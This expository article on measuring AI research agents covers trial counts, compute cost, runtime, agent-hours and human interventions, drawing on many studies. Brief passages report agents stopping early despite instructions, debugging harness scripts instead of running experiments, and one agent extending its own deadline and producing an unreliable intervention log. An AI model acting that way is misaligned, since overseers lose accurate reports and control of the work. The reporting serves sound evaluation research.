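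priority = ρ + q + ½ · √(ln(n + 1) / (m + 1))

Here ρ is the share of the chain's last five trials that improved it, and q is its current score relative to the best found so far. The last term depends on the total number of trials, n, and the number this chain has had, m. It raises the priority of chains that have had few of the trials. After 100 trials, it adds 0.76 to the priority of a chain with one trial and 0.23 to that of a chain with 20.

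To compare tasks, Yang and Cao divided each mean by the best score that any run achieved on that task. Fluid search averaged 0.780, and beam search, the best fixed method, averaged 0.718. Fluid search did almost as well as choosing the best of the four fixed methods for each task in hindsight, which would give 0.784.

The result may not fully carry over to new tasks. Fluid search copies features that had worked for the fixed methods, such as beam search's narrow start and evolutionary search's archive of varied candidates, and Yang and Cao tested it on the same twelve tasks.

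Gupta and colleagues offer some independent support. They simulated a strategy that starts 12 runs with different harnesses and cuts them to five, two and one at the quarter, half and three-quarter points, which takes as much compute as five complete runs. Its average score was slightly higher, at 85.75%, compared with 84.54% for five complete runs with different harnesses and 84.35% for five of the baseline. Stopping runs very early would be riskier, because the rank correlation between scores a tenth of the way through and final scores was only 0 to 0.47. By the halfway point, the correlation was above 0.70 in 11 of the 12 combinations.

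### Trials of unequal cost

Yang and Cao count trials so that they can compare search methods directly. They argue that this unit fits research in which testing candidates uses the most resources, and that search steps or model computation may be better when testing uses few. Testing used few resources in their own experiments, so by that rule model usage might have been the better unit. Model usage can differ a lot between agents. In *FML-bench* (2026), which compared research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, the agents' average use ranged from 0.93 million to 2.29 million tokens, although elapsed time hardly differed.

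In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), the supervising agent was the main expense. This agent, Claude Opus 4.6, revised the instructions and code for a second model, which wrote programs to play social dilemmas, games in which selfish play harms the group. Of the 100 trials across twelve runs, 7 tested the unmodified setup, 47 tested changes the agent kept, and 46 tested changes it discarded.

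The simulated games took 15 to 30 seconds per trial, but with the second model's work included, the trials took 36.6 of the 62.2 hours. Gallego attributes the other 25.6 hours, or 41%, to the supervising agent. That figure is the time left after subtracting the trials, based on file timestamps, so it would include any idle time. The supervising agent also used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of context per trial, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 for the second model, and accounted for most of the money spent. Reporting only that there were 100 trials would leave out the supervising agent's time, tokens and cost.

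For the Amazon book-recommendation system that Chandran and colleagues tested on 11 dates, each trial took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs and cost hundreds of dollars. Technical faults, such as running out of memory, ruined 18% of the 60 or more trials, or about 11. If each of these ran to its full length, together they used 100 to 200 hours of multi-GPU time.

A second Amazon system, which sorted books into categories, used one GPU for 6 to 52 minutes per trial. One trial of the first system used about 760 times as much compute, or about five times as much as all 150 trials of the second. If the two systems' trials were counted together, the second would account for 71% of the trials but 0.3% of the compute. The second system's agent tested one setting at least six times even though its instructions said that the setting had failed. These repeats used little compute, but the first system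 lost about five of its much larger trials in the same way.

When trials use this much compute, extra model usage can be worthwhile if it prevents wasted runs. Chandran and colleagues added a second agent to the first system to check and correct code before it ran. In its first use, this agent fixed 14 faults, one of which would have left an eight-GPU job running on a single GPU for more than ten hours. A token count would include the tokens used for the check but not the GPU time it saved.

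Measuring progress against dollars instead of trials solves part of the problem. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the area under the curve over money spent. In one of its comparisons, the cost of a step varied four- to sixfold within each run, and the same budget lasted for 53 trials with one method and 80 with another. But the budget covers only model calls, not the cost of testing candidates, so it would suit Gallego's study but miss most of the cost at Amazon.

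A full measure would add the two for each trial:

cost of a trial = model usage + GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour + other experiment costs

A difference in cost per trial can reverse a ranking based on the number of trials. If each trial in the ten-trial example cost $100 for system A and $5 for system B, A would spend $200 to reach 0.8 in two trials, and B would spend $45 to reach it in nine.

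## Measuring runtime

Runs with the same amount of compute and number of trials can take different lengths of time, depending on how many experiments run in parallel. SkyPilot's five-minute experiments add up to as much as 76 hours, but took eight hours on 16 GPUs. Either figure could be called the "runtime", so readers need to know whether a published runtime counts total experiment time or elapsed time.

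### One run, several runtimes

Wall-clock time consists of active time, when the agent or its experiments are working, and waiting time. A research agent may wait for the cluster to start a job or for a person to reply. It may also have to wait when it reaches the model provider's rate limit, which is the maximum number of requests or tokens a customer can use per minute.

The table shows a made-up run in which one agent tests one idea.

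| Hours | What happens | Type of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | The agent reads the task and writes the code | Active (agent) |
| 1 to 3 | The job waits in the cluster's queue | Waiting |
| 3 to 7 | The training job runs | Active (experiment) |
| 7 to 7.5 | The rate limit blocks calls to the model | Waiting |
| 7.5 to 8 | The agent reads the result and asks a person to approve it | Active (agent) |
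| 8 to 11 | The person is busy | Waiting |
| 11 to 12 | The agent writes the report | Active (agent) |

The wall-clock time is 12 hours, the active time is 6.5 hours, and the agent itself worked for 2.5 hours. A team with a deadline needs the 12-hour figure, while the 2.5-hour figure is useful for deciding whether to pay for a faster model, which could save at most 2.5 hours.

Evaluation software can subtract some of the waiting automatically. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops for testing AI models, can limit either clock time or working time, as UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* defines working time as clock time minus the time spent on unsuccessful model calls (such as those that the rate limit blocks) and on waiting for shared resources (such as the containers in which the agent's code runs).

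The choice between a clock limit and a working limit can decide whether a run succeeds. Inspect waits after each refusal before it tries again. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, the first wait is 3 seconds and the tenth is about 25 minutes, so the wait doubles each time. Eight consecutive refusals would therefore add up to 765 seconds of waiting, or nearly 13 minutes. An agent with a 15-minute clock limit would then have little more than two minutes left to work, while one with a 15-minute working limit would still have all 15.

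Working time is not fully comparable between providers either. Inspect cannot detect automatic retries by some providers' software, including Vertex and Azure AI, so it counts them as working time. The same agent could therefore appear slower through one provider than through another. Research teams also have to check how their software treats a job that queues on a separate cluster, since the wait could easily be counted as working time.

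### What parallel agents change

In the 12-hour run, each step depended on the result of the one before, so a second agent would not have shortened it. Other work is easier to divide among agents. Suppose a task consists of an hour of planning, eight independent tests of two hours each, and an hour to combine the results. One agent would take 18 hours. Several agents can share the tests, but each must first spend half an hour reading the plan.

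Agent-hours are the active time summed over all agents. For example, a run might start and end with an hour of work by one agent. In between, four agents work in parallel, each reading for half an hour and then spending four hours on two tests. The run takes 1 + 0.5 + 4 + 1 = 6.5 hours and uses 1 + (4 × 4.5) + 1 = 20 agent-hours.

| Agents | Wall-clock hours | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
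| 4 | 6.5 | 20 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 22 |

Extra agents shorten the wall-clock time but raise the agent-hours. A ninth agent would not shorten the run further, because planning, reading the plan, running one test and combining the results must happen in order. This longest chain of dependent steps takes 4.5 hours, so the run can't be shorter than that however many agents are used.

Adding agents can lengthen a run if they share one rate limit. UK AISI warns that sending too many requests at once usually makes an evaluation slower, because refused requests wait minutes before retrying.

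### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows how far the two measures can diverge. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that an initially smooth flow can break down and reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. A group of about 10,000 agents working in parallel found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

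Multiplying 10,000 agents by 88 hours gives 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent. This is an upper limit, because the group probably did not have that many agents the whole time. OpenAI first spread its agents over all the open prize problems and several easier problems. One of the easier ones was a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

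If the Euler agents were among the first to start, the enlarged group of about 10,000 agents ran for at most 38 hours. That would be at most about 380,000 agent-hours, plus the earlier work of the smaller groups. The count of 10,000 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and some agents may have been idle while waiting for messages from others.

The Euler solution may also have been part of the longest chain of dependent steps. If the Navier–Stokes proof depended on it, adding more agents to that problem on the first day would not have removed the 50-hour wait. The Euler work took at most 5,000 agent-hours. Navier–Stokes took 1.8 times as much wall-clock time and up to 176 times as many agent-hours.

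Even the wall-clock time depends on what counts as the end of the run. Finding a proof took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it, which brought the total to 105 hours.

OpenAI reports about 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes and 300 billion for all the problems together, but doesn't report input tokens. The Navier–Stokes total averages 41 tokens per second per agent if the work took 880,000 agent-hours, and 95 if it took 380,000. A reader can't tell which agent-hour estimate is closer without knowing how fast the internal model generates text.

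OpenAI's account gives no dollar figure, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives told journalists the solution had cost "millions of dollars". *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. This estimate excludes input tokens, which made up most of the bill in the 50-round example. It also uses the public price of a different model, and the internal model may cost OpenAI more or less than that.

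### What published runtimes leave out

Some published runtimes exclude the slowest part of the research. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of more than 50 agents that carried out three psychology studies on visual memory and mental imagery. Each study took an average of 16 hours and 54 minutes from the first idea to the finished manuscript, and used 32.5 million tokens at a cost of $114. The runtime excludes the time spent collecting data from the 288 online participants.

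Data analysis took half of the 17 hours, and figures took nearly four hours. The system set up the experiment on the recruitment platform in 30 seconds. A person then checked the settings and launched the experiment, and two experimenters monitored messages from participants until data collection ended.

The excluded part was also the most expensive. Participants received about $4,500 in total, 13 times the $342 spent on models for all three studies. The ratio would have been higher if the second and third studies had not reused data from the first.

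Wehr and colleagues compare the hours their system needs with the weeks or months research teams typically take. The comparison favours the system, because a human team's time would normally include recruiting and testing participants, while the system's 17 hours exclude data collection. A fair comparison would count data collection for both or for neither.

*Evolving and Executing Research Plans via Double-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) excludes experiments from its runtime measurements. The system has two loops. In the leader loop, agents write research plans, criticise them and combine the best ones. In the follower loop, other agents carry out the chosen plan, write the paper and revise the remaining steps as results come in. The researchers measured runtime with both loops, with only one and with neither.

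| Version | Seconds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loop | 212 | 575,005 |
| Follower loop only | 378 | 787,136 |
| Leader loop only | 1,016 | 859,461 |
| Both loops | 1,558 | 1,751,901 |

The full system takes seven times as long as the version with neither loop and uses three times as many tokens. The leader loop alone adds 804 seconds and about 284,000 tokens, while the follower loop alone adds 166 seconds and about 212,000 tokens. The leader loop therefore adds almost five times as much time as the follower loop, but only a third more tokens.

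The researchers exclude experiment time because it depends on the research problem. This makes sense for comparing the loops, since a long training job would hide the difference between them, but a user would wait longer than 26 minutes for a paper. If the experiments took ten hours, the full system would need only 4% longer than the version with neither loop. In Safdar and Saadeldin's run, leaving out queueing and training would have reduced the measured runtime from ten weeks to one.

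### Why runtimes are hard to compare

Two agents can take very different times to do the same amount of work, because runtime also depends on the provider's speed, the hardware and the harness. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured tokens and time for eight models on 102 short research tasks. In each task, the agent had to find several scientific papers, read particular figures and tables, and combine what it found. All the models used the same harness and tools. Two computer scientists with PhDs also did the tasks. The table shows four of the models, which newer ones have since overtaken.

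| | Total tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | Hours for the benchmark | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0 | 1.08 | 7.3 | 14.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 42.0 | 2.08 | 9.4 | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.1 | 2.06 | 10.1 | 39.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.7 | 1.87 | 15.8 | 35.4% |
| Human experts | – | – | 39.0 | 85.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro used 56% more tokens than GPT-5.2 but finished 27% sooner. This may be partly because it generated only half as much output, and generating text is slower than reading it. Kimi K2.5 took 68% longer than Grok 4.1 even though it used fewer input and output tokens. The most likely cause is the speed of the service that ran the model, although slow web searches would also add to the runtime.

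The researchers conclude that the agents need much less time than humans. This is doubtful for the less accurate models. The total time divided by the number of tasks solved was just under half an hour for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the same as for the experts, and about 15 minutes for GPT-5.2.

The harness can affect runtime as much as the model does. In Tripathy and colleagues' energy tests, the slowest harness took more than eight times as long as the fastest with the same model and workstation. Runtime also changes if the harness launches experiments in parallel or ends the agent's turn while a job runs.

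Limits on a run can also turn slow successes into failures. *EpiBench* normally allows ten tool calls per question. With a limit of five, many agents ran out of calls before they had gathered the evidence, and fewer tasks succeeded. Raising the limit to 15 made little difference, so ten was enough for most of the tasks the agents could solve. A time limit has the same effect, but the result also depends on the provider's speed, so an agent could fail a task when the provider is busy even though the same actions would succeed at a quieter time.

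### Success against a deadline

A benchmark with a single time limit doesn't show how the results would change with a longer or shorter one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) proposes two measures that would. The paper is about agents that operate websites and desktop software, but both measures also suit research agents.

A success-against-deadline curve shows the share of runs that have succeeded by each possible deadline. The deadline-miss rate is the share of runs still unfinished at a given deadline. The remaining runs finished in time but failed.

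Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks each. Agent A solves six of them, and all ten of its runs end within an hour. Agent B solves two tasks within an hour, another three within four hours and four more within ten hours. Its only failed run ends after nine hours.

| Deadline | A: succeeded | A: missed | B: succeeded | B: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 60% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
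| 10 hours | 60% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

A benchmark with a four-hour limit would rank A above B, 60% to 50%, but with a ten-hour limit B would rank well ahead. The miss rate shows why, since all of A's failures are wrong results, which more time would not fix, while all of B's failures at four hours are unfinished runs. Faster hardware might put B ahead even at the four-hour limit.

Both measures depend on the equipment, so Dong, Ma and colleagues ask for benchmarks to include the hardware and the compute limit too. Researchers could draw the whole curve from one set of long runs by recording when each run finished. But the curve may be inaccurate for agents that know their deadline. The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* chose its samples more selectively when it had a smaller budget, and an agent with less time might also change its plan.

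Sometimes the deadline comes from the environment, as when a link on a web page expires. For these cases the same paper proposes a measure that does not depend on hardware, called critical-window slack. If the agent has R opportunities to act before the window closes and takes the correct action at opportunity r, then:

slack = (R − r + 1) / R

An agent with five opportunities that acts at the second has a slack of 0.8. Acting at the last gives 0.2, and missing the window gives 0. Because the measure counts opportunities instead of seconds, a slow provider doesn't lower the score. For the same reason, it can't show whether the agent would be fast enough in a real laboratory, where a chemical reaction continues whether or not the model has replied.

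### Runtime and time horizon

An agent's runtime is different from its time horizon, although both are measured in hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time horizon to measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which the model has a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

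METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. The horizon on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, now doubles about every 3.6 months.

A model with a 27-hour horizon might finish a task of that length in two hours, and it might not be able to work for 27 hours. Doubling the model's speed would shorten its runtime but not change its horizon, unless a time limit had been cutting runs short.

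Wehr and colleagues report that their system analysed data for more than eight hours, and mention for context that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 50 to 55 minutes. The eight hours are the system's own runtime, which would also be long if the model were slow or kept repeating a mistake. To compare the system's performance with the horizon, they would have to time skilled analysts on the same work and measure how often the system succeeds at it.

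Human times are far more expensive to collect than runtimes. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original horizon estimates took human contractors eight hours or less, so measuring more capable models requires longer tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

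## Counting human interventions

In the 12-hour run, the agent waited three hours for a person to approve its result, although the approval may have taken only a minute. Elapsed time is therefore a poor guide to how much help an agent gets. To measure that help, a team has to count what people do during the run, and the total depends on which actions the team includes.

### What counts as an intervention

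A person can set the goal, grant permission, correct an error, change direction, restart a stalled process or end the run. A person can also just watch. The table shows what the person does in an invented run of 100 steps, where each step is one action by the agent or the person.

| Steps | What the person does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Writes the research question | Sets the goal |
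| 11–12 | Corrects a file path and reloads the data | Corrects an error |
| 30 | Approves the use of eight GPUs | Grants permission |
| 41–45 | Drops the current idea and sets up a new dataset | Changes direction |
| 70 | Restarts the agent after a crash | Restarts |
| 99–100 | Cancels the last experiment and closes the run | Ends the run |
| Six times during the run | Reads the log for ten minutes | Watches |

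A researcher interested only in scientific help would count two interventions, the correction and the change of direction. Adding the permission and the restart gives four, and adding the goal and the end of the run gives six. If each reading of the log also counts, the total is twelve.

Safdar and Saadeldin's list of nine interventions includes the goal and the end of the run, so the comparable figure here is the total of six. Reading the log isn't an intervention, but it takes an hour in this example and needs its own entry, as does the daily oversight in the ten-week run.

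### Four measures from a study of web agents

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, studied how people work with an agent that operates websites. Twenty people did 20 tasks each, such as finding a flight within a budget. They could pause the agent, take some steps themselves and then let it continue. An intervention event is an unbroken series of steps in which the person is in control. The study defines four measures for each user:

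frequency = intervention events / all steps

intensity = human steps / agent steps

position = average of (step number / total steps in the run), taken over all human steps

handback rate = events after which the agent acts again / all events

The invented run has five events, 11 human steps and 89 agent steps. The step numbers of the human steps add up to 537.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
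|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 5 / 100 | 0.05 |
| Intensity | 11 / 89 | 0.12 |
| Position | 537 / (11 × 100) | 0.49 |
| Handback rate | 4 / 5 | 0.80 |

The handback rate is below 1 because the person kept control after the last event. The person acted as early as step 11 and as late as step 100, although the position measure suggests help in the middle of the run. None of the four measures includes the research question or the hour spent reading the log.

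Frequency also depends on how finely the harness divides the agent's work. If it recorded ten small steps for each of the agent's 89 steps, with the same human help, the frequency would fall from 0.05 to below 0.006. Frequencies are therefore hard to compare between harnesses.

The study's figures are not fully consistent. The formula for intensity divides human steps by agent steps, but the caption of the results table describes intensity as the percentage of all actions that were human. For the invented run, the formula gives 12.4% and the caption's definition gives 11%. The paper also reports 1,476 human steps in 400 tasks, or 3.7 per task, but its averages per task are only 1.6 for the standard tasks and 0.9 for tasks that the participants chose themselves. The total of 1,476 may include pausing and resuming the agent.

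Guo and colleagues used the four measures together to sort the participants into four groups. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. "Takeover" users also intervened rarely, usually late in the task, and then tended to finish it themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent, and "collaborative" users made short, early interventions and returned control. Grouping users by frequency alone would combine those who trust the agent to finish with those who give up on it.

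Participants sometimes intervened when the agent had not made a mistake. Some asked it to buy toothpaste or a similar product without naming a brand, and only realised they had a preference when they saw what it was doing. The same problem arises in research when the brief leaves out a constraint that seems obvious to its writer.

### How long an agent can be left alone

Robotics researchers faced a similar question two decades ago, when they wanted to know how many robots one person could control. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring neglect tolerance, the time a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The other quantity they needed was interaction effort, the time a person must spend to get the robot working well again. Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can supervise,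 is then:

fan-out = (neglect tolerance + interaction effort) / interaction effort

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) expresses the number of robots one person can supervise as the time a robot is active divided by the time the person spends interacting with it. If a research agent can work alone for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, one person could supervise (55 + 5) / 5 = 12 agents. This is an upper limit, because it assumes no two agents ever need help at once and the person can switch between projects instantly. The ten-week run took one to two hours of oversight a day, so a person working eight hours a day could supervise four to eight such runs.

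Neglect tolerance is harder to measure for research agents than for robots, because a stuck robot is easy to notice, while an agent that has misread an early result may keep submitting plausible experiments. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. In the larger of its two collections, the error typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. Timing an agent until something visibly goes wrong would therefore greatly overstate how long it can safely work alone.

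### One-time fixes and recurring decisions

An agent may need less help once its developers have fixed the problems that came up the first time, as Fei and colleagues argue for MatHarness, the system that studied copper–zinc catalysts. People could guide it only through messages and approvals that the harness recorded, so its list of 16 interventions should be complete.

| Type of intervention | Number | What people did | Expected to recur? |
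|---|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | 1 | Set the research objective | Yes |
| Local correction | 3 | Matched simulations to suitable hardware, restricted which processes the agent could stop, and fixed a restart fault | No |
| Method constraint | 1 | Set a threshold for rejecting distorted structures | No |
| Goal steering | 2 | Widened the main question and split the results into two papers | Yes |
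| Approval or escalation | 9 | Approved the plan, the compute budget, changes of scope and the final claims, among others | Yes |

The paper writes the total as:

H = H(cap) + H(run)

H(cap) is the number of one-time interventions that build up the system's capabilities, and H(run) is the number that each run needs. In this case, H(cap) was four and H(run) was twelve. After each of the four one-time fixes, the system stored the solution as a reusable instruction, and the problem did not return. Fei and colleagues therefore expect H(cap) to shrink towards zero over later campaigns and propose H(run) as the real measure of autonomy.

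If they are right, the average number of interventions over k campaigns is 12 + 4/k, which gives 16 for one campaign, 14 for two and 13 for four. Even with perfect reuse, the average could never fall by more than a quarter, because 12 of the 16 interventions were decisions that the researchers expect to make again.

The one-time part shrinks to zero only if later campaigns resemble the first. If every later campaign needs n new fixes, the average approaches 12 + n instead of 12. One of the four fixes, the threshold for distorted structures, applies to the energy difference that this study measured, so a different question would probably need a new rule. The hardware and process rules are useful on the same or a similar cluster, and the restart fix with the same simulation software.

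The evidence comes from a single campaign and shows that the fixes kept working for the rest of it, on the same machines and material. To test the claim, the researchers would have to run several more campaigns, some on quite different problems, and count the new corrections in each.

The division into two kinds is also debatable. In one of the nine approvals, a person adopted a setting for the accuracy of the simulations as a permanent rule. This seems as much a one-time fix as the threshold, and counting it as one would make the split five and eleven. The number of approvals also depends on MatHarness's design. The list includes no refusals, so a version with fewer compulsory checkpoints might have reached the same result with fewer interventions.

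One simulation kept restarting without making progress because a file had been truncated. In its discussion of self-correction, the paper credits MatHarness with tracing the fault, but its list of interventions includes the fix as a human correction, and an appendix mentions a "one-time human diagnosis". A log needs to record finding a fault separately from repairing it. Otherwise, the same event can count both as human help and as proof that the agent managed alone.

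### Five runs with no human advice

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five consecutive runs whose logs contain no research advice or requests for permission. A person had set only a broad area, societal problems that could be studied with open data. The agent then chose its own question, such as whether satellite data help to map small wetlands, ran the analysis on a laptop and wrote a paper.

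A second AI agent, the management agent, supervised each run. It sent 12 messages to resume work after the research agent reached its subscription's usage limit, and two more after the model was at capacity. It also passed on five reviews written by a third agent. Without the management agent, a person would have had to send these 19 messages. The human's tasks were to approve the instructions, set an access key and open a terminal.

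The same five runs therefore had no scientific interventions, 14 restarts by software and a few minutes of human preparation. Waits caused by usage limits took up 13.9 of the 62.8 hours needed for the five first drafts, or 22%. The waits would have been longer if a person had to restart the runs and had been asleep.

The five runs without advice also came after a lot of development. Fujimura had already carried out 13 other runs and changed the instructions between them, for instance because the agent kept choosing questions about computer systems. This work belongs with MatHarness's one-time interventions, but a log that starts with the first of the five runs would leave it out.

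The five runs are better evidence than MatHarness's single campaign that early effort can reduce the help an agent needs later. The instructions stayed the same throughout, and nobody had to correct the agent. But the runs were very similar. Four of the five papers used the same kind of annual satellite data, and the last two drew on the same wetland inventory. A project with slow simulations or laboratory equipment might have needed new corrections.

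The reviewing agent also did some of the correcting that people might otherwise have done. It raised 40 points about the first drafts, and the research agent accepted all of them at least in part. In one draft, the abstract presented satellite data as an improvement, although scrambled versions of the data had produced changes just as large. The final paper said that no improvement had been established. Without the reviewing agent, a person might have had to find the mistake, so the number of human corrections can be compared between two systems only if their automatic checks are known.

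An agent's own log of interventions can be unreliable. In three of the runs, after the harness had shortened the conversation, the research agent treated an old message to resume as a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura therefore took the times from the management agent's records.

### The work of keeping agents going

In other projects, people do this work themselves and don't count it. Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026), in *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, used agents to improve a search system for telecom fault reports at Nokia Bell Labs. Their best system put a relevant document first for 34% of queries, compared with 38% for the company's best human-designed system. They describe the supervision as minimal but conclude that the agents needed "babysitting".

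All the agents were prone to idling or stopping early, even when instructed never to stop, and they often used too little of the available GPU memory. Cursor's agent also often repeated experiments. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, tended to explain how to start a multi-agent run instead of starting it, and it launched other agents only once in dozens of attempts. Claude Sonnet sometimes tried to debug the surrounding scripts instead of running experiments.

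Min and colleagues handled the stops with a short script that resumed the session every time it ended. People no longer had to restart the agent, but the script made it look more reliable than it was. With such a script, neither an agent that stops every ten minutes nor one that works all night needs a human restart. A log would have to include automatic restarts to show the difference.

The paper reports neither the number of interventions nor the hours of supervision. The best campaign used about one GPU-week for 17 experiments, while the whole project took ten weeks, including the design of the harness. A reader can't tell how much of those ten weeks needed someone's attention.

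### What happens in everyday use

The largest measurements come from coding agents, whose users are often present and can step in. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed the use of Claude Code and of Anthropic's models in other companies' software. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

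If people had only become less attentive, success should have stayed the same or fallen. The two trends together suggest that the agent improved, provided the tasks were about as hard in December as in August. But the number of interventions per session would also fall if people started splitting their work into shorter sessions.

As users gain experience with Claude Code, they approve individual actions less often but interrupt the agent more often. Claude Code normally asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions, where a turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

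Whether experienced users intervene more or less than beginners depends on whether approvals count as interventions. Suppose a beginner and an experienced user each go through 100 turns of ten actions. The beginner approves every action and interrupts five times, for a total of 1,005 interventions. The experienced user approves nothing and interrupts nine times.

Users also interrupted for different reasons. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, so counting every interruption as a failure would underestimate the agent.

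The agent can also stop to ask a question, and it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Developers could lower the number of interventions by training the agent to ask fewer questions, without making it any better at the work.

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Turn length measures how long the agent actually worked alone, which can be much shorter than its neglect tolerance because a turn also ends when the agent finishes a short task.

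Other deployed systems run for similarly short periods without human intervention. According to Wang and colleagues, Pan and colleagues studied 86 systems in 26 fields and found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. This limit may be a deliberate safety rule, so it doesn't show that the agents would have failed if they had run longer. In Anthropic's data from other companies' software, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, probably in part because approving every step becomes impractical in a long task.

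### Interventions that were needed

All of these figures count interventions that occurred, which can be more or fewer than the number required. An intervention is required if the result would be worse without it. A person may approve a plan that the agent would have carried out correctly anyway, or fail to notice an error that ruins the run.

No people took part in Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, so the intervention count was zero. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Human review could have caught the error in 31 of the runs, according to an AI model's estimate from the records, but nobody tested this by repeating the runs with a reviewer present.

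Human supervisors don't always catch an agent's mistakes. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

Suppose that two teams each intervene four times in 100 decisions by their agents, and that an expert later examines all 100.

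| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions made | 4 | 4 |
| Interventions made that were needed | 4 | 3 |
| Needed but not made | 1 | 12 |
| Share of needed interventions made | 80% | 20% |

Team A's agent needed help five times and Team B's needed it 15 times, but Team B was inattentive and missed ten of those. Both teams would therefore report five interventions, even though Team A's agent was more competent.

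An expert rarely has time to check every decision, but could check a random sample of those where nobody intervened to estimate what the team missed. The team could also plant known errors in some of the agent's work and record how many the supervisor notices. This would measure the supervisor's attention, but not how often the agent makes real mistakes.

To find out whether an intervention was needed, a team could save the state of the run just before it and continue several copies with the intervention and several without. If eight of ten copies succeed with the intervention and only two of ten without it, the intervention probably mattered. If eight succeed with it and seven without, ten copies of each are too few to tell. Repeating a whole campaign like MatHarness's this way would be very expensive, so the team might compare only the next few experiments.

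To compare two agents fairly, a team would have to give them the same tasks and the same supervisors, assigned at random. It would also have to fix the standard that the results must meet, because that standard affects how much help the agents need. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of agents for business tasks, calculates the share of cases that people would have to review for a system to reach a set reliability. Wang and colleagues point out that two of its systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone. To reach the same 76% target, people would have to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

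The required share also depends on how good the reviewers are. As a simple example, suppose that an agent is right in 70% of cases, that people review a random selection, and that the target is 76%. If the reviewed cases come out right 90% of the time, the share needing review is:

(0.76 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 30%

With reviewers who are right only 80% of the time, it rises to 60%. *READY or Not* found the same effect when it lowered the assumed success of human review from 90% to 80%. The average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points, and under 311 of the 496 policies tested, people had to review every case.

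## Human guidance, review and rework

An intervention count covers only what people do during a run. People also have to prepare the task, check the output and fix its errors. Review time is the time they spend checking the output, whether or not they change anything. Rework is the time they spend correcting or redoing it.

A project with fewer interventions can therefore take more human work. The table compares two hypothetical runs of the same project, one in which the supervisor corrects the agent often and one in which the supervisor writes a detailed brief and then leaves the agent alone.

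| Human work | Frequent corrections | Detailed brief |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the task | 2 hours | 5 hours |
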